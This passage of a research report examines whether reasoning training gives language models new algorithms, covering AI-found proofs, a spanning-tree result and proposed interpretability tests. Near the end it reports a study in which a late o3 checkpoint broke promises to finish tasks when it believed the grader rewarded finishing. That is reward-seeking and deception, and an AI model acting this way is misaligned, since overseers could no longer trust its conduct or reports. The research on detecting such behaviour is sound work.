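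Sawin explains why people had missed that step. Any single field of the relevant kind gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so a mathematician who tries a few richer fields sees no improvement and has no reason to try an endless series of them. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. Tsimerman had also thought of increasing the degree, but this seemed daunting because it involved many choices about the primes and the size of the region. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working through such choices without getting overwhelmed.

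Gowers thinks the hints would be fairly short in total. Wood likewise believes that a group of suitable experts would have found a counterexample if they had been asked to look for one and given as much time as they spent studying the model's proof. These opinions suggest that the model combined familiar techniques with unusual persistence and breadth of knowledge. Shankar gives it more credit, and considers current models capable of "original ingenious ideas".

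These judgements compare the model with mathematicians. To show that reasoning training gave it a new procedure, researchers would have to know how many hints its base model needs. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation, but its announcement does not mention a base model.

Published successes are also a poor guide to how reliably a model can carry out such a search, because they are selected from many attempts. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. In the October release, according to Fortnow, the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. This low rate isn't evidence for retrieval over reasoning, since mathematicians also fail at most open problems.

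### A linear-time algorithm for spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. For example, if the points are towns and each link's weight is the length of cable it needs, the tree connects the towns with the least cable. A simple method is to sort the possible links by weight and go through them from the lightest, keeping each link that joins two parts not yet connected. Sorting makes this slower than linear time, in which the number of steps grows only in proportion to m, the number of links.

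University of Illinois lecture notes list a 1995 algorithm that runs in linear time by making random choices. The fastest known algorithm without random choices, published by Bernard Chazelle in 2000, takes time proportional to m × α, where α is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist in practice. Removing this factor without using randomness was still an open problem in 2025, according to lecture notes from the University of Alberta.

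In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree deterministically in linear time. In a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

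A linear-time algorithm may have existed for 27 years. In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) gave a method that is provably as fast as any that works by comparing costs, but they could not determine its exact running time. If the new algorithm also uses the costs only by comparing them, then the 1999 algorithm must run in linear time too, and researchers had lacked only the knowledge that linear time is possible.

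There seems to be no public account of how Astra reached its ideas, not even an edited summary like the one for the unit distance proof. The researchers' statement is good evidence of who supplied the ideas, but it does not cover how many attempts Astra made, what it tried first or which known techniques it adapted. Newer papers often come with material for checking the result rather than an account of how it was found. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) appeared two days later, cites the spanning tree paper, acknowledges AI help and includes files for checking its results in Lean.

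### Finding an algorithm and running one

Astra wrote the spanning tree algorithm for a computer to run, so the result doesn't show that a reasoning model ran a new algorithm in its reasoning chain. Astra could design the method by reasoning about networks in general, perhaps with a few small examples, without carrying it out on a large network.

The same is true of another result in the October release, a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the method taught in school. A model can prove this bound without multiplying any large matrices in its reasoning chain.

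The procedure Astra followed during its search is the one that matters for the dispute. It may have proposed a method, looked for a network on which the method was too slow, and repaired it, as algorithm designers have long done. Or it may have used a way of searching that its base model never produces.

A transcript of one reasoning chain might not be enough to show whether the model ran a new algorithm. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI describes Astra as a family of models built to run long tasks by coordinating multiple agents. If several agents worked on the spanning tree problem, part of the procedure may be in how the software divided the work and passed results between them.

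## How the claim could be tested in a frontier system

To test whether reasoning training gave a frontier model a new algorithm, researchers have to say which algorithm they mean before they read the model's chains. Otherwise they can describe almost any successful chain as an algorithm after the fact. Eberle and colleagues build this rule into a proposal called AlgEval, in which researchers would keep a list of basic operations, along with simple tasks that require them and known ways networks carry them out. They would then predict how a model combines these operations on a harder task, and disable the relevant parts of the network to check the prediction.

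Eberle and colleagues tried this on versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described a small tree of connected rooms, and the model had to answer a yes-or-no question about a path to a goal room. The candidate algorithms were breadth-first and depth-first search. The researchers assumed that each layer performs one search step, and took that step to be the pair of rooms that the layer represented most similarly. On average, 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first order and 24% matched a depth-first one, so neither algorithm fitted.

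This mismatch is evidence against the two algorithms only if the assumption about layers is right, and one layer could well do several steps. A written chain avoids this problem because its steps appear in order, but researchers then have to show that the model uses what it writes.

### A game with two possible methods

In subset sum, a textbook problem, the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given target, such as 100. One method tries every subset. Each number is either in or out, so there are 1,024 subsets of 10 numbers and 1,048,576 subsets of 20. Another method goes through the numbers one at a time and keeps a table of the totals it can reach so far. There are 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the table has at most 1,010 entries for 10 numbers and 2,020 for 20.

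Both methods almost certainly appear in a model's pretraining data, possibly with many solved examples. An invented rule makes stored answers useless. Suppose the numbers are on tiles in a row, and a player goes along the row once, taking or skipping each tile and adding up the numbers taken. Whenever taking a tile brings the total to a multiple of 7, the total drops by 3. The model has to count the different totals, up to 100, that the player can finish with. Researchers can draw new numbers to replace the 7 and the 3 in every puzzle.

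For the tiles 4, 6, 3 and 8, the table looks like this:

- Start: 0
- After tile 4: 0, 4
- After tile 6: 0, 4, 6, 10
- After tile 3: 0, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10, 13
- After tile 8: 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 17, 18

The answer is 12. When a player with a total of 4 takes tile 3, the total becomes 7 and drops back to 4. A player who skips tile 3 also has 4, so one table entry covers both routes. Because routes merge like this, using the table takes less computation than trying every subset.

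The researchers could then commit to a specific claim: after reasoning training, the model solves this game by keeping a table, and its pretrained version doesn't do so in 10,000 attempts. They would give up the claim if any of the following happened:

- The final model's chains roughly double in length with each added tile.
- Changing an entry in the table usually fails to change the later entries that depend on it.
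- The pretrained version produces the table within the 10,000 attempts.

A positive result would mean that training taught the model to find and adapt the method in an unfamiliar setting. That would meet this report's definition of a new procedure, even though the idea of such a table is old.

### How length and errors grow

The two methods cost about the same for 10 tiles, so a test at that size could not tell them apart. The difference appears when the row gets longer. The last two columns of this table assume that the model makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, that its mistakes are independent, and that any mistake spoils the answer:

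| Tiles | Subsets to try | Table entries, at most | Accuracy when trying every subset | Accuracy with a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,010 | 90% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,515 | 4% | 86% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,020 | practically 0% | 82% |

At five tokens per step, a full table for 20 tiles takes about 10,000 tokens, while trying every subset takes more than five million. A model that reliably solves 20-tile problems in 10,000 tokens can't be writing out every subset.

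Changing the limit of 100 provides a second check. If the researchers raise it to 200 and use larger tiles, the table can double in size while the number of subsets stays the same. *Critical Thinking* (2025) similarly separates two kinds of difficulty. It describes tasks as finite automata and varies the number of states and the number of state changes independently, to see how each affects the chain length a model needs.

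Textbook formulas for running time poorly predict how many tokens a model will use. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 12 standard problems on lists of 10 to 100 numbers. The rank correlation between average chain length and worst-case running time was between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On lists of 80 numbers, one large model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum, even though sorting has fast methods and no known method solves subset sum quickly on every input. Sorting requires the model to write out the whole list, but it can often solve subset sum by checking a few promising combinations.

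Researchers should therefore run each candidate method as a program on the actual tiles and count its steps, instead of relying on the formula. Asking the model for the number of possible totals also helps, because it then can't stop at the first combination that works.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues also cut off each chain at several lengths, up to 16,000 tokens, and made the model answer from what it had written so far. A model that keeps a table should rarely give the correct final count until it has almost finished the last row. If it usually answers correctly after half the rows, it either computed the rest without writing them down or used another method.

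Computation that the model doesn't write out in its chain can distort the whole curve. A model that combines three tiles in one forward pass will write fewer rows, and a model that can solve the puzzle without a chain may still write one. To address this, researchers can give the model the same puzzles with the chain turned off and concentrate on the sizes where it fails without it.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* describes such a comparison for GPT-5.2. One task was to decide whether a list of up to 101 bits had more ones than zeros. As the lists grew, accuracy fell to chance with reasoning off but stayed nearly perfect with it on, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number, the model did well with reasoning off, and its chains hardly grew with reasoning on.

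Such a curve bears most directly on "more serial steps". If the model solves 20 tiles with a chain but fails without one, and filler tokens of the same length don't help, the written text is probably supplying steps that a single pass lacks. The curve can also rule out a procedure, but it can't show that the model uses a particular one. Growth in proportion to the number of tiles would fit the table, but it would also fit any other method that goes through the row once and does a similar amount of work at each tile.

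### Changing one entry

State editing applies the test with the altered line of cups to the table the model has written. For the tiles 4, 6, 3 and 8, the researchers stop the model after the row 0, 4, 6, 10, change the 10 to 11, and let it continue. What it should answer depends on its method:

| What the model does | Answer after the change |
|---|---|
| Works from the altered row | 10 |
| Totals each subset separately, with the same change to the line for tiles 4 and 6 | 11 |
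| Goes back to the tiles and recalculates | 12 |

In the first case, the last row becomes 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 17, 19. In the second, the change removes only the total 10, because the model calculates the total of every other subset from the tiles. An answer of exactly 10 is much stronger evidence than just any wrong answer, since almost any disturbance could cause a mistake.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a test of this kind on chains of two to six lookups. The entries were made-up words, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. For each step, the researchers chose a different entry and worked out which final answer should follow from it. When they put that entry into the written step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time.

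They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at the words of that step with activations from a run in which the step had the other entry. The model then gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they put the same activations at a random place. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. But replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so the replacement method may account for part of the difference between its results and those of text edits.

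In a frontier model, text edits could also understate this reliance. A strong model may correct an edited row that gives 4 + 6 as 11. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore or override text they did not write. Researchers could instead sample many chains, pick those in which the model made its own mistake, and check whether the mistake carries through to later rows. They should also make harmless changes, such as reordering the items in a row, to measure how often an edit disrupts the model for unrelated reasons.

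Another way to prevent corrections is to make the changed value part of the task. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, did this with arithmetic problems of linked operations. They fixed one intermediate value at a new number and used a program to compute the exact new answer. Each altered problem was a new task, so this method tests whether a model can carry a changed value forward rather than whether it relies on its own earlier text.

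Their main finding is that counting only the altered problems whose original version the model had solved would inflate its accuracy. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the original problems. It gave the right answer to 50.7% of all the altered problems, but to 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved. This difference of 7.4 percentage points arose partly because those problems had fewer operations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for a smaller model. Their figures may therefore be too high for the problems as a whole, especially for the smaller model.

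A successful edit would show that the model follows the procedure it writes and that the text carries the state from one step to the next, which supports "more serial steps". It can't show when the model learned the procedure, so researchers have to repeat the test on earlier versions to find out.

### Following the method through training

The most important way to test whether a procedure is new is to compare the pretrained checkpoint, several checkpoints from reasoning training and the final model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training.

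Each model should get the same number of tokens per puzzle rather than the same number of attempts, because chains usually grow longer during training. For example, 20 million tokens allows 10,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens or 1,000 attempts of 20,000. The researchers should try both attempt lengths with the pretrained model, since the shorter limit might cut it off before it finishes a table.

The researchers also need to bring out what the pretrained model can already do. On one set of school-level problems, a base model with worked examples in its prompt did almost as well as its RL version. The researchers could tune the prompt on separate puzzles, give worked examples from unrelated tasks, and train the model briefly on the answer format alone. They must not include a worked table at this stage, because the model could copy the method from it.

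In a separate trial, researchers should show the pretrained model an example table for another game. If the model never comes up with the table on its own but can fill one in after seeing the example, it already has the necessary operations. If the final model then comes up with the table without help, training taught it a new procedure, but probably not a new mechanism. If the pretrained model makes many mistakes even with the example and the final model makes few, a new internal mechanism is more plausible, though better use of existing components could also explain the difference.

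Pass@k would miss some of this because it counts only right answers. A pretrained model might set up the table, make an error in the third row and give the wrong total. That attempt still shows that the model can produce the method, so the researchers have to classify chains by the method the model uses.

With thousands of chains, most of this work has to be automatic. Interpretability researchers have developed a way to sort chains by algorithmic step:

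1. They sample about 1,000 chains for one problem.
2. A strong language model reads roughly 100 of them and lists the strategies, with words or phrases typical of each.
3. Software looks for these phrases and labels each stretch of every chain with a strategy.
4. Each chain becomes a short sequence of strategies. Together, the sequences form a map of how often the model moves from one strategy to another.

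When the problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, the method identified two main strategies: converting the number to decimal, or counting four binary digits for each base-16 symbol. Many chains switched between the two several times, so assigning one strategy to each chain can be misleading. This switching would have been hard to see in a single chain.

For the checkpoint comparison, the language model should read chains from every stage of training, so that a method that appears late also gets a label. Because the labels depend on wording, they can credit the reasoning model with keeping a table when it only mentions one and then guesses, or miss a table that it keeps without using the expected phrases. A program should therefore replay the written rows and count how many follow from the row before.

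If the table never appears in 10,000 attempts by the pretrained model, the model could still produce it as often as about once in 3,300 attempts, at 95% confidence. The intermediate checkpoints help to interpret this result. If the method appears in one chain in 5,000 at an early checkpoint and then spreads steadily, it was probably present but rare before training. A method that is absent for a long time and then appears suddenly is more likely to be new, though small improvements can also add up to a sudden rise.

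The comparison can mislead in both directions. If developers put reasoning chains into the pretraining text, the pretrained checkpoint may already have learned methods from earlier reasoning models. Distillation during reasoning training could also have passed on a teacher model's method. A later checkpoint may work through several rows without writing them out, so the researchers would also need to run the chain-free test at every checkpoint.

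### Finding and removing a new component

To test for a new internal mechanism, researchers have to compare what happens inside two checkpoints. One tool is a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns a common list of features from two models at once. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes how a crosscoder can sort features into those found only in the base model, only in the reasoning model, or in both. Steering with some of these features made the reasoning model finish early or keep going. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces a version that reserves separate features for each model, which makes it better at finding features unique to one model.

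Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the change more directly. They replaced all of a reasoning model's feedforward layers with those of its base model. Beside each layer they added a small network, trained to supply what was missing. These networks consist of separate features, so the researchers could remove some and see what the model lost.

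The researchers' most detailed study was of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language model classified only about 9% of the features as related to typical reasoning behaviour, 37% as responding to technical content and 48% as ordinary language features. The researchers then removed about 5,600 features that led the model to write words such as "wait". Its answers became less than half as long, but its accuracy did not fall on three of the four tests. A feature can therefore come from reasoning training and strongly affect the text while adding little to the model's ability to solve problems.

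In the tile game, a useful component might merge routes that reach the same total. The test would go as follows:

1. Run an early checkpoint and the final model on the same correctly written tables.
2. Look for features that are active in the final model when two routes meet, but absent from the early checkpoint.
3. Remove them from the final model, and check whether it stops merging routes but can still add and copy lists.
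4. Remove the same number of other features as a control.
5. Add the suspected component to the early checkpoint and see whether its tables improve.

The test should use more than one benchmark. Park and colleagues identified a few attention heads from an early stage of RL and halved those heads' output in a base model. The model's score fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on AIME 2024 but rose from 56% to 63% on MATH. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would have concluded either that the heads were essential or that they hurt performance.

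A component that passes the removal test may still not be new. Hu and colleagues point out that a feature can mark a superficial change, such as a layer writing the same result at a different scale. Their method also covers only the feedforward layers, so it would miss a mechanism in the attention layers. Researchers would have to search the early checkpoint for anything that already does the same job, perhaps in a different kind of list problem. They could also try to rebuild the skill from the early checkpoint's parts, much as Venhoff and colleagues did with base models. If they succeeded, they would not need a new mechanism to explain the skill, though a failed attempt would not prove that one exists.

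### Who could run these tests

Each test requires a different level of access:

| Test | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Growth in length and errors | Token counts and a way to turn the chain off |
| State editing | The raw chain and permission to continue from an altered version |
| Comparison of checkpoints | The pretrained model, several later checkpoints and enough computing time for thousands of attempts |
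| Removal of components | The weights and activations of at least two checkpoints |

For the leading commercial models, outsiders usually have only part of the access that the first row requires. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, GPT-5.2's reasoning could be turned off and its tokens counted. The Claude models the paper considered allowed neither, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's tokens could be counted but its reasoning could not be turned off completely. Companies also withhold the raw chains and the pretrained checkpoints, which rules out the other three tests.

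Asking the model to reason in its visible answer is a poor substitute for reading its hidden chain. With hidden reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 often refused to count the ones in a list step by step, or gave a wrong total without working through the list. It scored nearly perfectly with hidden reasoning on, which suggests that it can count them there. So the method a model writes in its answer may differ from the one in its hidden chain.

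A July 2026 study shows that companies can arrange better access. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the outside safety organisation Apollo Research, compared successive checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. To test whether the model's behaviour was aimed at pleasing its grader, they trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards.

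At a late checkpoint, the model broke a promise in order to finish its task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also published extracts from the chains.

A test for new algorithms would need much the same arrangement, plus the pretrained model, because the published comparisons cover only the RL run, from early to late. The last test would also need access to activations. OpenAI may have found it easier to share o3, which was more than a year old by then, than to share a current model. An older model would still be enough to establish whether reasoning training at a leading company has ever produced a new algorithm.

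Before drawing conclusions about o3, Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please a different party. The method identified the right party each time. Researchers could run a similar check for the tile game. They could take an open base model that never produces the table, teach one copy the table method by imitation, and train a second copy only to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. A reliable set of tests should find a new procedure in the first copy and none in the second.

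Open models also allow further tests. Researchers can download pairs such as Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained versions, read every chain and alter any activation. They can also run the reinforcement learning themselves, save a checkpoint every hundred steps, and decide whether the training problems include anything like the tile game. These experiments would show whether RL can produce the method and under what conditions, but not whether it did so in a particular commercial model, whose developers used a different base model, different problems and probably far more training.
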